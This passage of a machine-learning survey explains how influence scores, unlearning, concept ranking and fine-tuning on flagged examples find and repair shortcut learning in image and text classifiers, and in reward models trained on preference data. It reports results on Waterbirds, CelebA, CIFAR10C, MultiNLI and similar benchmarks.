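Self-influence shows how much an image matters to the model's own fit, but not whether the image teaches the shortcut or contradicts it. A pelican in a forest and a blurred landbird in a forest can both score high. To tell them apart, one can choose a set of reference examples, such as validation images of waterbirds on land, and estimate how each training image affects the loss on them. With R(θ) for the average loss on the reference examples, the influence formula becomes

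reference influence(z) = ∇R(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ*)

If the value is positive, removing z would raise the loss on the reference examples, so z helps the model predict them. If it is negative, z makes those predictions worse.

A single aligned image can both harm and help the classification of conflicting images. Training on a landbird in a forest strengthens the link between forests and landbirds, which harms the classification of waterbirds on land, but it also teaches the network what landbirds look like, which helps. In Fazla and Hashemi's terms, a training step on an aligned image does net harm to a conflicting one if the shortcut is stronger than the task signal. In the illustration with 95 aligned and 5 conflicting examples, the two features are equally strong, so the effects cancel exactly. Blurred birds on their usual background should be among the most harmful images because they teach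 the network little about the task. This fits Mulchandani and Kim's finding that networks learn a weak shortcut mainly from hard images.

The scores are also relative, because at a minimum of the total training loss, the gradients of all training examples sum to zero, and so do their reference influences, whatever the reference set. Some images will therefore have negative scores even in a dataset without a shortcut. This also explains why conflicting examples tend to have larger scores. If 95 aligned examples together do as much harm as 5 conflicting ones do good, the average conflicting example has 19 times the influence of the average aligned one.

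### Removing the examples that harm the worst group

D3M (Jain and colleagues) uses reference influence to clean a training set. It requires a validation set with shortcut labels, so that the group of every validation image is known.

1. For each validation image z and training image i, compute the TRAK score τ(z)_i, which estimates how much training on image i raises the margin of z.
2. Average these scores over the validation images in each group g. The result, τ(g)_i, is the estimated effect of training image i on that group.
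3. Combine the group averages into one group-alignment score per training image, with more weight on groups where an ordinary model has a high loss ℓ_g:

   A_i = Σ_g exp(β·ℓ_g)·τ(g)_i / Σ_g exp(β·ℓ_g)

4. Remove every training image with a negative A_i and train a new model on the rest.

Averaging works because TRAK predicts a margin by adding up the scores of all training images. These sums can be very inaccurate for groups of similar images, so the method should be judged by the accuracy of the retrained model.

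The constant β determines how much weight the worst group gets. At β = 0 all groups count equally, and for very large β only the worst one counts, which is a poor choice if the model does badly on two groups. Jain and colleagues set β to 1 without tuning it. The table shows the resulting weights for hypothetical losses on the four Waterbirds groups.

| Group | Loss | Weight at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
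| Landbirds on land | 0.1 | 13% |
| Waterbirds on water | 0.1 | 13% |
| Landbirds on water | 0.5 | 20% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.5 | 54% |

Suppose a training image raises the average margin of landbirds on land by 0.02, lowers that of waterbirds on land by 0.01, and has no effect on the other groups. Its score is about −0.003, so D3M removes it. If the groups were weighted equally, the score would be positive and D3M would keep the image.

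Jain and colleagues tested D3M on Waterbirds and three other datasets. In CelebA-Age, the model classifies a face as young or old, and in CelebA-Blond, it classifies a person as blond or not. Gender is the shortcut in both. In MultiNLI, the model classifies how two sentences are logically related, and negation words are the shortcut. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA-Age | CelebA-Blond | MultiNLI |
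|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 57.9 | 56.7 | 45.9 | 67.2 |
| Auto-D3M | none | 81.0 | 76.0 | 83.8 | 75.0 |
| D3M | validation | 87.2 | 75.6 | 90.0 | 76.0 |
| DFR | validation | 89.0 | 70.4 | 88.4 | 74.7 |
| Group DRO | training and validation | 72.5 | 74.8 | 90.6 | 77.7 |

DFR keeps an ordinary network's features and trains a new last layer on a balanced validation set. It beats D3M only on Waterbirds, where the validation set contains 133 images of waterbirds on land and the training set only 56. DFR trains on those 133 images, while D3M uses them only to score training images.

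The gains over ordinary training are large and consistent, but the comparison with Group DRO on Waterbirds is less reliable. Group DRO scores 72.5% here, almost 19 points below the 91.4% that *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* reports for the same method and dataset. Jain and colleagues used a ResNet-18, and a difference in network size may explain part of the gap.

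On CelebA-Age, D3M also removed far fewer images than balancing the groups would. The training set has 40,000 images in the majority groups and 10,000 in the minority groups, so balancing discards 30,000. D3M debiased the model by removing about 10,000, which leaves at least three quarters of the majority images. Most aligned images therefore seem to do little harm, or to teach enough about the task to make up for it. Removing every image with a negative score discarded slightly more images than was best.

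TRAK scores take much more computation than a BCSI pivotal set, which requires only three short training runs. TRAK uses 100 models, each trained on half of the data, which at a fixed number of epochs is about as much computation as 50 ordinary training runs. It also computes a gradient for every training and validation image with each model.

### Inferring the groups from the scores

D3M can't discover an unknown shortcut because it needs a validation set already labelled with the shortcut. Auto-D3M instead guesses these labels from the TRAK scores. It assumes that a model's predictions for waterbirds on land depend on different training images than its predictions for waterbirds on water.

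For each class, Auto-D3M stacks the score vectors of the validation images into a matrix, with one row per validation image and one column per training image. It then finds the top principal component, the direction in which the rows vary most. A cut-off along this direction splits the validation images into two groups. Jain and colleagues place the cut-off so that the group with lower accuracy contains 35% of the class. The remaining steps are the same as in D3M.

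Auto-D3M scores 81.0% on Waterbirds, 23 points above ordinary training and 6 below D3M. On CelebA-Age it does as well as D3M. On MultiNLI, however, the researchers looked through the components and picked the one that captured negation, so they had to know the shortcut.

The 35% share could also cause problems elsewhere. In the Waterbirds validation set, as in the test set, half of each class is conflicting, so a group of 35% must leave out at least three in ten of the conflicting images. If a validation set instead had the same shortcut as the training data and a minority fraction of 5%, at most one in seven images in the supposed minority group would be conflicting, and the group's average would mostly reflect aligned images. Auto-D3M uses no shortcut labels on Waterbirds, but it benefits from a validation set that someone balanced using such labels.

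Kumar reached nearly the same accuracy with much less computation. Rebalancing the training data with the images flagged by the blur test raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when he used the true groups. His network was larger than Jain and colleagues', so we can't rank the methods from these figures, but there is little reason to train 100 models if Waterbirds is typical.

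### Using a measure of bias as the reference

*Fast Model Debias with Machine Unlearning* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) replaces the reference loss with a direct measure of how much the model relies on a given attribute. The measure, B, is the average absolute change in the model's predicted probability between paired inputs that differ only in that attribute, such as the same digit in two colours. B is 0 for a model that ignores the attribute and can reach 1 for a model that uses nothing else. Putting ∇B in place of ∇R in the influence formula gives each training example's effect on B. An example is harmful if removing it would lower B and helpful if removing it would raise B.

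The experiment used a version of Colored MNIST with only 3s and 8s, in which 80%, 90% or 95% of the images had their digit's usual colour. The model was a logistic regression, for which influence estimates are relatively accurate. At all three levels, the harmful images were mostly bias-aligned and the helpful ones mostly bias-conflicting. The helpful images also had larger individual effects, as expected if the scores sum to roughly zero and there are few conflicting images.

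This is the clearest evidence that reference influence separates the examples that teach a shortcut from those that contradict it. But the setting was about as easy as possible, with two digits, two colours and a linear model.

Chen and colleagues then make the model "unlearn" the harmful examples without retraining. They move the parameters by the sum of H⁻¹∇ℓ over these examples, which is the influence estimate of how removing them would change the parameters. A second version replaces each harmful example with the same example in the other colour. A third applies this replacement step to a small external set of examples and their other-colour counterparts, without using the training data. On the version of the dataset with 95% aligned images, test accuracy rose from 59.2% to 85.5% when they unlearned harmful training images and to 85.9% when they used 200 external examples and their counterparts.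 B fell from 0.46 to 0.16 and 0.15 respectively. If such pairs are available, ranking the training examples isn't needed for this repair, although it may still help to explain the bias.

Producing the pairs requires knowing the suspected attribute and being able to change it without changing anything else. That is simple for the colour of a digit but not for the gender of a face. For CelebA, Chen and colleagues instead paired photographs of different people with the same target label and opposite gender who were otherwise as similar as the annotations allowed. *Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) applies a version of their method, among other unlearning strategies, to vision models.

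### Do the most influential images share the background?

A simpler check is to use one test image as the reference and look at the backgrounds of the most influential training images. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted birds onto skies and dogs onto a bamboo forest, then trained a small convolutional network on 8,600 of these images to tell birds from dogs. The network learned the shortcut, since it classified 97% of empty skies and forests as "bird" and "dog" respectively. For 50 inputs with a spurious background, they used influence functions to rank the training images and examined the top 1%, or 86 images. On average, 91% of these also had the spurious background, with a standard error of 2.4 points.

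The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common such backgrounds were in the training set for this test. In the paper's main experiment, every bird is against a sky and every dog is in bamboo. If the influence test used the same images, and "spurious" meant the same background as the input, random picking would already give about 50%, so the lift would be 1.8. Every image with the same background as the input would also show the same animal, so the ranking could be based entirely on the animals. A better test would include birds in bamboo and check whether the most influential images for them show birds or bamboo. Adebayo and colleagues warn that confirming the result would take much more testing.

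### Text and human preferences

*Influence Tuning* (Han and Tsvetkov, 2021), an earlier work on influence and shortcuts in text, used influence as a training signal. In one of its datasets, the language model BERT had to classify sentences as short or long. Each sentence began with the prefix "Negative" or "Positive", which matched the correct class 90% of the time. If a model ignores the prefix, long training sentences with either prefix should have equal influence on its prediction for another long sentence. After ordinary training, the training sentences that shared that sentence's prefix had more influence.

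Han and Tsvetkov measured influence by gradient cosine, the dot product of two examples' gradients divided by the lengths of both, so it runs from −1 to 1. They alternated between normal training and steps that reduce

(average influence of same-prefix examples − average influence of different-prefix examples)²

where all the examples belong to the same class as the reference sentence. The gap at the end of training shrank from 0.093 to 0.035, compared with 0.019 for a model trained without the prefixes. Test accuracy rose from 76.0% to 80.5%, about half of the way to the 85.0% reached without prefixes. On a grammar task whose shortcut held for 99.7% of the training sentences, accuracy rose from 75.3% to 88.2%.

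The method needs shortcut labels for at least some of the training data. With only 5% of the labels, Han and Tsvetkov's method still averaged 78.2% and 81.7% accuracy on the two tasks, excluding runs that failed to fit even the training set. A variant that needs less computation compares the network's internal representations of two sentences instead of their gradients. It reached 82.2% accuracy on the sentence-length task, higher than the full method.

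More recently, researchers have applied influence scores to the human preference data used to train AI assistants. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. If annotators tend to choose the longer or more flattering answer regardless of quality, the reward model can learn length or flattery as a shortcut. The examples that teach this shortcut are then mislabeled, unlike the aligned images in Waterbirds, so the right fix is clearly to correct the labels.

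Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, simulated both biases. They took 15,000 comparisons and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers, or 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones (which flatter or simply agree with the user). They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the altered data and scored every comparison by its influence on a validation set chosen to oppose the bias. For length, this set contained 2,629 comparisons in which the preferred answer was both helpful and short. For sycophancy, it contained 171 in which the preferred answer was helpful and objective.

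The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen flipped comparison scores worse than a randomly chosen unflipped one, so a random score has an AUC of 0.5. Influence reached 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, while scores based on distance, confidence or entropy reached about 0.6. If the two groups' scores formed bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier calculation for BCSI, flagging as many comparisons as were flipped would give a precision of about 32% for length and 16% for sycophancy, or lifts of roughly 5 and 4. Influence also did somewhat better than asking GPT-4o which answer was more helpful, but GPT-4o dates from 2024 and current models might well do better.

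The choice of reference set mattered more than its size. About 50 comparisons were enough for accurate detection, but a set from a different preference dataset lowered the AUC for length to 0.620. Trying a new reference set takes little additional compute. For 100,000 comparisons, computing and compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours, but computing the influence scores from them took only another 92 seconds. This makes it practical to test for one suspected bias after another, provided that someone can describe the opposite of each bias.

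Min and colleagues also applied the method to the original labels, which had no planted bias. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most harmful comparisons to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. This 3.6-fold lift is similar to the simulated results but comes from real annotation errors. Length may not have caused all 47 errors, since influence scores can also pick up other kinds of wrong labels.

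### From flagged examples to a named shortcut

A person who looks through a ranked list of harmful images may misjudge what they have in common. If the dataset has further annotations, one can average the scores over each combination of label and attribute. Jain and colleagues did this with CelebA's annotations for features such as hair colour and glasses. Among the most harmful combinations in CelebA-Age were young people with grey hair and old people with bushy eyebrows or a five o'clock shadow. Retraining without the five worst combinations raised worst-group accuracy from 56.7% to 68.4%. Removing individual images instead raised it to 75.6%.

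Many images in these groups had annotation errors, such as platinum blond hair recorded as grey. This error could mislead a person who takes "young with grey hair" as a description of the problem, but it would not have misled the model, which is never given the hair annotation.

Without annotations, one can start from the images at the extremes of Auto-D3M's principal component. For the ImageNet class "tench" (a fish), the extremes separated photographs with people from those without, and for "cauliflower", cooked from uncooked. Jain and colleagues then described the groups in words, sorted the validation images by group and ran D3M. Worst-group accuracy rose from 63.6% to 79.6% for cauliflower and from 35.6% to 51.9% for strawberries, where the groups differed in whether the fruit was on a plate. The automatic groups did almost as well on both. For tench, the automatic version gained only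 2 points, which could easily be chance, because each class has only 50 test images.

**Training feature attribution** shows which part of a training image matters. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, compute a training image's influence on a test image, then take the gradient of that influence with respect to the training image's pixels. The resulting heat map shows the regions where a small change would alter the influence most.

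In one experiment, the training photographs of sheep had a red square in the corner, and those of cows did not. The network then often misclassified sheep without the square as cows. Grad-CAM, a standard method for highlighting the important parts of a test image, mostly highlighted the sheep. It could not have shown the cause, because the test images had no square. The most influential training images were sheep with the square, and heat maps of those images highlighted the square.

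A second experiment varied the share of dog photographs with a coloured patch from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, the network increasingly mistook ships with the patch for dogs, and more of the highlighted pixels in the most harmful training images fell inside the patch.

Bacha and George use gradient cosine because plain influence functions mostly returned outliers and badly fitted images. Dividing by the gradient lengths removes this tendency, and the remaining images look more like the test image. The same division would make self-influence useless, since every gradient has a cosine of 1 with itself, so finding exceptions and explaining a prediction require different scores.

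Someone still has to interpret the maps. Adebayo and colleagues showed 54 people a dog-breed classifier's predictions, along with heat maps of the test images, and asked whether they would recommend the classifier for sale. When the classifier relied on backgrounds, the median answer was 2 for two types of map and 3 for the third, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted unexpected regions, but some recommended the classifier anyway.

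**Gradient-based concept ranking** generates candidate names for the shortcut. It works on a finished model and ranks visual concepts instead of training examples. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, need only a held-out set with class labels:

1. Cut the images that the model assigns to a class into patches, and factor the network's activations on them into about ten concepts. Each concept is a direction in activation space that can be present to some degree but never negative.
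2. Take the held-out images that the model wrongly left out of the class (false negatives) or wrongly included (false positives). Shift each image's activations by one gradient step that reduces the loss, without changing the model.
3. Score each concept by how consistently this step adds it to false negatives and removes it from false positives.
4. Pass the patches that activate the top concepts most strongly to an image classifier with an open vocabulary, which suggests words for them.

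The scoring assumes that a waterbird mistaken for a landbird still looks like a waterbird, and that the mistake comes from the missing water. On Waterbirds, the gradient step added a "sea" concept to such images and removed it from landbirds mistaken for waterbirds, while a concept for the bird itself changed much less. The suggested words included "bamboo" for landbirds and "wave" and "sea" for waterbirds. Suppressing the top concepts at prediction time raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, while suppressing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7%.

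The names were less helpful on CelebA, where the known shortcut for blond hair is gender. The top concepts had names such as "hair", and judging by the patches, they seemed to capture its shape and length. Suppressing them still raised worst-group accuracy from 43.4% to 53.8%. Gender is spread over the whole face, so a method based on small patches can find only local signs of it. Training feature attribution would probably have the same difficulty with gender or with CIFAR10C's corruptions, which affect every pixel. Vitry and colleagues also point out that their method needs enough misclassified images, which a held-out set with the same shortcut as the training data may not provide.

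For text, a shortcut can be an exact rule that a computer can check. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to read unlabelled training examples and propose surface patterns as short programs, such as a test for the word "never". The method keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data. A second language model then edits examples to remove each pattern while preserving the meaning, and the pattern counts as a shortcut only if the classifier's prediction shifts.

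This last step matters because a correlation in the training data is not enough to show that a particular model has learned the shortcut. In MultiNLI, for example, "never" is strongly associated with the label "contradiction". Of the ten patterns that Ravuru and Srivastava tested there, BERT relied on nine, but RoBERTa, a similar model trained on the same data, relied on only six. RoBERTa ignored patterns for "contradiction" that BERT used.

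## Repairing a model with the flagged examples

Jung and colleagues repair a model by fine-tuning it on the pivotal set, the images that three biased detectors all rank in the top 100 of their class. The model can come from ordinary training or from an existing debiasing method. The gains range from almost nothing to 19 points, and detection precision explains only part of the variation.

### The fine-tuning procedure

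Each iteration has three steps:

1. Compute the average cross-entropy on the pivotal set.
2. Draw the same number of random images from the rest of the training set and compute the average cross-entropy on them.
3. Add the two and update all layers of the network, with a weight of 0.1 on the random images:

loss = L(pivotal set) + 0.1 × L(random remaining images)

Jung and colleagues run 100 iterations on every dataset, and their pseudocode reinitializes the last layer before the first iteration. This may matter because a fully trained network already fits most of the flagged images, and it would learn little from images whose loss is near zero.

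Both terms are averages, so the pivotal set always has 91% of the weight, regardless of its size. The table shows the share of the total weight that falls on conflicting images, given the precision of each pivotal set, and the share that would fall on them in a dataset without a shortcut.

| Dataset | Precision of the pivotal set | Weight on conflicting images | Share in a dataset without a shortcut |
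|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 64% | 59% | 50% |
| Biased FFHQ | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| CIFAR10C, 0.5% | 46% | 41% | 90% |
| CIFAR10C, 5% | 97% | 88% | 90% |

On the two-class datasets, errors in the pivotal set are useful because a perfectly precise set would put 91% of the weight on conflicting images, which could teach the model the reverse shortcut, that birds over water are landbirds. A user with a very pure two-class set should probably raise the weight on the random images from 0.1 to about 1. With ten classes, a perfect set would give almost exactly the right balance at a weight of 0.1. Jung and colleagues tried other weights only on CIFAR10C, where a higher weight slightly lowered accuracy at a minority fraction of 0.5% and raised it at 90%.

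### Why the last layer isn't enough

Retraining only the last layer would need less computation than retraining the whole network. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* reports that this matches or beats more complicated methods, given a small set of images in which the shortcut doesn't hold. The last layer computes a weighted sum of the features from the layers below, so retraining it can shift weight from the background to the bird, but only if the network has already learned a feature for the bird.

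Training on data with a strong shortcut puts little pressure on a network to learn other features. On CIFAR10C with 0.5% bias-conflicting training examples, ordinary training reaches 20.5% test accuracy, compared with the 10% expected from a model that predicts from the corruption alone. Jung and colleagues found that retraining only the last layer fell short in highly biased settings like this one, so they update every layer.

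The two papers disagree less than their claims suggest. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) varied the balance of both the original training set and the retraining set. Last-layer retraining helped only when the retraining set was better balanced than the original data, and the result was then close to training the whole network on data with the better balance. Minority examples made up about 5% of the most biased training sets, and the networks started from pretrained weights. At 0.5% and without pretraining, the network may not have learned the features that last-layer retraining needs. Medical images are also a difficult case. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) found that last-layer retraining could improve performance on the worst group but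 left the model susceptible to shortcuts.

### Accuracy after repair

The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after fine-tuning. The measure is again worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, accuracy on conflicting images for Biased FFHQ, and accuracy on an unbiased test set for the other datasets.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Repaired | SelecMix | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST, 0.5% | 71.8 | 75.9 | 84.5 | 87.6 |
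| Colored MNIST, 5% | 96.3 | 96.8 | 98.1 | 98.1 |
| CIFAR10C, 0.5% | 20.5 | 26.6 | 37.6 | 38.7 |
| CIFAR10C, 2% | 29.0 | 40.8 | 47.5 | 52.7 |
| CIFAR10C, 5% | 40.2 | 49.3 | 54.9 | 59.7 |
| Biased FFHQ | 53.5 | 56.0 | 63.1 | 65.8 |
| Waterbirds | 68.7 | 87.6 | 74.7 | 89.7 |
| NICO | 39.6 | 43.5 | 33.9 | 44.3 |

Jung and colleagues applied the repair to four kinds of starting model on a total of nine versions of Colored MNIST, CIFAR10C and Biased FFHQ. Average accuracy fell in only one of the 36 cases, though the gains on Biased FFHQ are within the noise.

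Fine-tuning doesn't replace a good starting model. On CIFAR10C at 0.5%, the repaired ordinary model is still 11 points below unrepaired SelecMix. The pivotal set there contains about 92 conflicting images, or nine per class, which is very little for learning what each class looks like. On Waterbirds, however, the repaired ordinary model is 13 points above unrepaired SelecMix. The Waterbirds model is a ResNet-50, and other studies of this dataset start it from ImageNet weights. If Jung and colleagues did the same, their network already had features for recognizing birds, and fine-tuning mainly had to make it use them.

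### How much of the gain comes from balancing the classes

The pivotal set is built from equal numbers of candidates per class, so fine-tuning on it also tends to correct class imbalance. This could matter a lot on Waterbirds, where landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one. Fazla and Hashemi report 81.2% worst-group accuracy from ordinary training with the two classes weighted equally, without detecting bias-conflicting examples, compared with 68.7% at Jung and colleagues' starting point.

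Class balance is probably not the whole explanation, because choosing the images with Arnoldi-based influence, also 100 per class, brought no improvement (unless that result is a reporting error). Fine-tuning on 100 random images from each class would test this directly.

The case for class balance is stronger on CivilComments, the dataset of toxic and neutral comments. Starting from a model trained with Just Train Twice, Jung and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy from 63.7% to 78.5%. But Dharmasiri and colleagues reached 77.4% by training on a random 40% of the comments, with the classes balanced as far as possible. Two versions of the dataset are in use, so the comparison is only approximate. On MultiNLI, whose classes are already balanced, the repair raised worst-group accuracy by 3.4 points, from 70.2% to 73.6%.

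*Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reported gains of up to 17% from class-balanced last-layer retraining, even when the retraining data was as imbalanced between groups as the training set. Hill and colleagues attribute much of the gain to comparison with ordinary models weakened by a poor method of class balancing.

The repair also lowered average accuracy on CivilComments considerably, from 92.6% to 86.9%. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much worse it is to misclassify comments from the worst group than comments in general.

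### Repairing a model that has little bias

A user without shortcut labels may repair a model that doesn't need it. CIFAR10C at a minority fraction of 90% has no shortcut, and fine-tuning with the usual settings lowered an ordinary model's accuracy from 76.0% to 73.6%. Training with a debiasing method from the start loses more accuracy. On the same data, SelecMix reaches 65.8% and *Learning from Failure* reaches 63.4%.

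A larger pivotal set removes the loss. The table shows the accuracy of the ordinary model when each detector selects 100 or 2,000 images per class.

| Minority fraction | Before repair | 100 per class | 2,000 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65.6 | 65.6 | 71.3 |
| 50% | 71.3 | 70.6 | 74.5 |
| 70% | 74.9 | 73.2 | 75.8 |
| 90% | 76.0 | 73.6 | 76.1 |

When 30% of the training images are bias-conflicting, repairing the model with the larger set gives a gain of nearly 6 points, while the smaller set has no effect. Before the intersection, the larger selection contains 20,000 of the 45,000 training images, so at 0.5% it would consist almost entirely of aligned images. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the better size would require knowing how strong the bias is.

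### Running time

Fine-tuning takes 1.1 minutes on CIFAR10C. The whole repair, including the three detectors, takes 12.5 minutes, or 4.9 if the detectors run in parallel. Jung and colleagues compare these figures with the full training time of other methods, but they don't count the time needed to train the model they repair. The next table adds that time for the 0.5% version, with everything run in sequence.

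| Procedure | Minutes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 22.6 | 20.5 |
| *Learning from Failure* | 33.6 | 25.3 |
| Ordinary training and repair | 35.1 | 26.6 |
| SelecMix | 352.5 | 37.6 |
| SelecMix and repair | 365.1 | 38.7 |

Without a trained model to start from, the repair takes about as long as *Learning from Failure* and is about as accurate. It is faster for someone who already has a trained model. These times are not strictly comparable, though, because the self-influence code uses a different software library from the rest.

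### Does better detection give a better repair?

The gain doesn't seem to depend on precision alone. The pivotal sets of Biased FFHQ and Waterbirds have almost the same precision, 66% and 64%, yet the ordinary model gained 2.5 points on one and 18.9 on the other.

Jung and colleagues ran a better test by keeping the dataset fixed. They repaired SelecMix models on CIFAR10C using either the examples one detector selected or only those that three detectors all selected. The second set is smaller, but a higher proportion of its examples are bias-conflicting.

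| Minority fraction | Detectors | Conflicting images in the set | Precision | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1 | 133 | 13% | 37.6 | 36.4 |
| 0.5% | 3 | 92 | 46% | 37.6 | 38.7 |
| 1% | 1 | 249 | 25% | 40.1 | 40.8 |
| 1% | 3 | 182 | 68% | 40.1 | 46.2 |
| 5% | 1 | 763 | 76% | 54.9 | 59.3 |
| 5% | 3 | 416 | 97% | 54.9 | 59.7 |
| 30% | 1 | 976 | 98% | 62.2 | 67.0 |
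| 30% | 3 | 281 | 99.9% | 62.2 | 64.5 |

Precision matters a great deal when most flagged images are aligned. At 1%, the purer set gained 6 points, while the larger one gained almost nothing despite containing more conflicting images. At 5%, raising precision from 76% to 97% made no clear difference. At 30%, both sets were nearly pure and the larger one did better. Once precision reaches somewhere around 70%, raising it further seems to help little, and the variety of conflicting images seems to become more important.

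Kumar splits each class into images that his blur test flagged and images that it didn't, then retrains the network with all four groups equally represented. On Waterbirds, this brought most of the gain that using the true groups would give, although only about a third of the flagged images were bias-conflicting. He argues that recall matters more than precision here, because giving extra weight to a bias-aligned image does little harm.

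However, accuracy rose by 23.5 points on one conflicting group, waterbirds over land, and by only 3.2 on the other, landbirds over water. The higher precision for waterbirds probably explains part of this gap. After rebalancing, conflicting images made up about 27% of the waterbirds the network saw and 18% of the landbirds, up from 5% for both. Rebalancing with the true groups would make both shares 50%, and it raised accuracy on landbirds over water by 11.9 points. So precision still matters when retraining on all the data, but less than when fine-tuning on a small set.

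When the weights are good, even a very small minority can be enough to repair the model. Jo and colleagues tested their method POTER, which uses validation images with shortcut labels, on Colored MNIST. When they reduced the minority fraction from 20% to 1%, worst-group accuracy fell only from 98.4% to 95.1%.

### Training a new model on the hardest examples

Dharmasiri and colleagues tested the link between data bias and robustness on ten datasets. They selected subsets, balanced the classes as far as possible, and trained a new model on each subset for the same number of iterations. Subsets with the highest EL2N scores, which measure prediction error, were consistently less biased than random ones. The table shows the worst-group accuracy of models trained on each kind of subset. The shortcut in this version of UrbanCars is an object beside the car.

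| Dataset | 5%: random | 5%: hardest | 10%: random | 10%: hardest | 40%: random | 40%: hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 44.7 | 31.9 | 40.5 | 68.5 | 58.2 | 74.6 |
| UrbanCars | 44.4 | 27.2 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 52.0 | 54.0 |
| MetaShift | 55.4 | 6.2 | 58.5 | 11.4 | 73.8 | 78.5 |
| CivilComments | 66.6 | 7.2 | 77.9 | 5.0 | 77.4 | 63.0 |

At 5%, the less biased subset gave the less robust model on all four datasets. At 40%, the hardest examples were better than random ones on six of the ten datasets, equal on one and worse on three. On CelebA, with hair colour as the label, the easiest 40% gave 79.0%, compared with 58.9% for random examples and 38.3% for the hardest.

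Training on small subsets can hurt average accuracy as well as worst-group accuracy. The model trained on the hardest 10% of CivilComments had an average accuracy of 10%, far below chance. The hardest neutral comments probably look toxic and the hardest toxic ones look neutral, so a model trained only on them learns to reverse the labels.

To separate difficulty from bias, Dharmasiri and colleagues used the true groups to build subsets with the same number of examples from each group. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, choosing the hardest examples in each group gave worst-group accuracy similar to or lower than choosing random ones. Detection precision would be the same for both kinds of subset, since it depends only on how many examples are bias-conflicting. This is a problem for any method that selects from the top of a ranking, including BCSI.

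Leaving out the 3% of examples with the highest scores often helped when the hardest subset had failed badly, for example at 5% on Waterbirds and at 10% on MetaShift. On Waterbirds, 3% is about 144 images, which probably include many of the 240 conflicting ones. Although the subsets became more biased, the models became more robust, presumably because the discarded images also included mislabelled and very unusual pictures. Choosing examples of medium difficulty was less reliable. At 10% on Waterbirds, it gave 47.2%, compared with 68.5% for the hardest examples.

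These results apply only partly to fine-tuning. A new model trained on the 240 hardest Waterbirds images has to learn from them what birds look like, whereas a fine-tuned model has already been trained on typical images. Jung and colleagues reached 87.6% with a pivotal set of at most 200 images.

### Choosing by two kinds of difficulty

Fazla and Hashemi also train new models on subsets, but use their TCSL scores, which measure the difficulty of the shortcut and of the task separately. They cluster the images by loss curve, draw at random from the cluster marked as conflicting, and fill any remaining places from the other cluster. For small subsets they usually spread these places over 50 levels of task difficulty, and for larger ones they take the images with the easiest task signal.

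The table gives worst-group accuracy for subsets of 10%. The shortcut in this version of UrbanCars is the background.

| Training data | Waterbirds | MetaShift | Colored MNIST | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, classes weighted equally | 81.2 | 73.2 | 56.6 | 66.0 |
| Random 10% | 62.2 | 66.0 | 1.8 | 51.1 |
| Highest EL2N | 88.1 | 35.2 | 52.7 | 28.5 |
| TCSL selection | 91.9 | 79.4 | 83.4 | 84.3 |
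| Conflicting first, using shortcut labels | 92.7 | 70.1 | 71.7 | 84.0 |

EL2N does well on Waterbirds and very badly on MetaShift, where results also varied widely between runs (±19.6). Low precision can't be the only reason. The MetaShift subset holds 180 images and the dataset has 300 conflicting ones, so the selection in the last row should consist entirely of conflicting images, and it still reached 70.1%. With 20% subsets, EL2N reached 77.6% on MetaShift, slightly above the TCSL selection's 76.9%.

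Training settings also matter. For the same score, dataset and subset size, Fazla and Hashemi report 88.1% on Waterbirds and Dharmasiri and colleagues 68.5%.

Fazla and Hashemi then replaced their clusters with the true groups, which amounts to perfect detection. Worst-group accuracy rose by only 0.2 points on Waterbirds and 0.9 on UrbanCars, so a better detector could add almost nothing on those two datasets. It rose by 4.9 points on Colored MNIST and by 8.5 on MetaShift with subsets of 20%, although the MetaShift accuracies with clusters and with true groups both vary by more than 4 points.

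Training on the small subset doesn't save time, because the new model makes ten times as many passes over it. With scoring included, the whole procedure takes about as long as two ordinary training runs. But the selected images can be reused to train other architectures. On Waterbirds, subsets chosen with a ResNet-50 also improved three other architectures by 8 to 16 points.

### Choosing the size of the set

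The best subset size depends on the number of conflicting images, which the user doesn't know. Fazla and Hashemi's results on Waterbirds show how much this matters. The second column of the table gives the share of conflicting images in a subset that includes all 240 of them.

| Subset | Conflicting share | Worst group, shortcut labels | Worst group, TCSL | Average accuracy, TCSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
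| 10% | 50% | 92.7 | 91.9 | 92.8 |
| 20% | 25% | 87.5 | 90.6 | 96.7 |
| 40% | 13% | 86.6 | 88.6 | 92.6 |
| 60% | 8% | 83.5 | 83.5 | 95.1 |
| 80% | 6% | 81.5 | 83.7 | 96.9 |

The two kinds of image happen to balance at a size of 10%, which would be a poor choice for a dataset with five times as many conflicting images. Even on Waterbirds, a user who cares about average accuracy might prefer 20%, which lowers worst-group accuracy by 1.3 points and raises average accuracy by 3.9.

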